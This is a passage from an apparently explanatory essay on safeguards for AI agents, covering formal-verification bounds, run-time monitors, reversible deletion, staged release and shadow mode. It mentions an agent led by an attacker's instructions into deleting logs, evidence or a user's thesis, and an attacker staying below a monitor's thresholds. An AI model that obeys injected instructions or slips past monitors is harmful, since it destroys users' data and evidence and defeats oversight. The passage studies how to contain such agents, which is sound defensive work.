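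The evidence for the first claim is good. Months of searching found no protocol faults in three complicated verified systems, while Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems had many. The CompCert result is stronger, because the same tests found optimisation bugs in every other compiler. Still, Derek Jones objected in a 2017 mailing-list message, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, that the fair comparison is with other methods given the same resources. Neither study made that comparison, and a team that spent the same effort on testing and review might also have produced unusually reliable software.

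The second claim depends on the case:

| What goes wrong | Could a better specification or proof prevent it? | What limits the damage otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow in Lean's runtime | Only with a proof about the runtime | A sandbox that doesn't rely on Lean |
| Database file called `orders.log` | Yes, if someone foresees it | Confinement to `LOG_DIR`, which doesn't protect this file |
| Fifty calls in a row | Yes, with a limit on the total | Confinement to `LOG_DIR` |
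| Thesis moved into `LOG_DIR` | Yes, with a condition on the tool that moves files | Nothing in the log module's proof |
| One day instead of 30 | Yes, with a fixed minimum | Confinement to `LOG_DIR` and 100 files per call |
| Deletion of evidence someone needs | Only for files already marked as evidence | Confinement to `LOG_DIR` and 100 files per call |

The bounds hold in most of these cases and are worth having. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions can't use the log module to delete the user's photographs directly. But a bound helps only if the worst outcome it allows is tolerable. If `LOG_DIR` contains the only record of a break-in, deleting one file there may be the worst thing the agent could do. The runtime overflow, by contrast, might let an attacker escape the bound. A harness should therefore enforce its most important limits at least twice, using mechanisms that don't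 share code.

### Monitoring, undo and staged release

A run-time monitor can detect an unusual number of deletions in total, a jump in the clock, or a tool being called every second. It observes the real machine, including conditions that the proof left out. VeriGuard's monitor can also stop an action and have the agent make a new plan.

A monitor built from the same specification as the module repeats the specification's mistakes, so it would have accepted the swapped SSH values. It is better to base at least one alarm on something independent of the specification, such as how many logs the agent deleted on a typical day last month. Such alarms will sometimes stop legitimate work, and a slow, careful attacker may stay below the threshold. They also come too late for leaks, because blocking later messages doesn't recover data that has already been sent.

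Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. The log module could move old files to a holding directory and delete them permanently after 30 days. This would have saved the thesis if the user had looked for it within that time. The files still take up disk space while they are held, so someone will be tempted to shorten the delay. The agent must not be able to empty the holding directory. Some deletions have to be final, for example when a law requires a company to erase personal data.

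Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that L3M's undo can't take back anything that has left the machine, such as a web request. The harness has to limit those actions in advance.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines all at once, after its own validation software had passed the file, and millions of machines crashed. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at between 5.4 and 10 billion dollars. The cause was an ordinary software update with no AI agent involved, although they describe it as an ungoverned automated agent. A staged release sends a new version to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Trying the update on a few hundred machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because it crashed machines straight away.

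Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. Suppose a fault affects each machine with a probability of one in a thousand per day, independently of the others. The chance of seeing it at least once on m machines over d days is

1 − 0.999^(m × d).

If a fault affects about one machine in a thousand each day, a week of testing on ten machines has about a 7 per cent chance of revealing it, and a week on a hundred has about a 50 per cent chance. After a release to 10,000 machines, the same fault would affect about ten of them every day.

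An agent that runs on a single machine can't stage a rollout across a fleet, but it can run the new module in shadow mode, in which the module lists the files it would delete while the old version does the actual deleting. Comparing that list with the old version's deletions would reveal the batching fault only if the directory held more than 100 old logs during the trial. A short trial would also miss harm that appears later. If, in its first week, the module deletes the only record of a break-in, nobody may notice until an investigator asks for the file months later.
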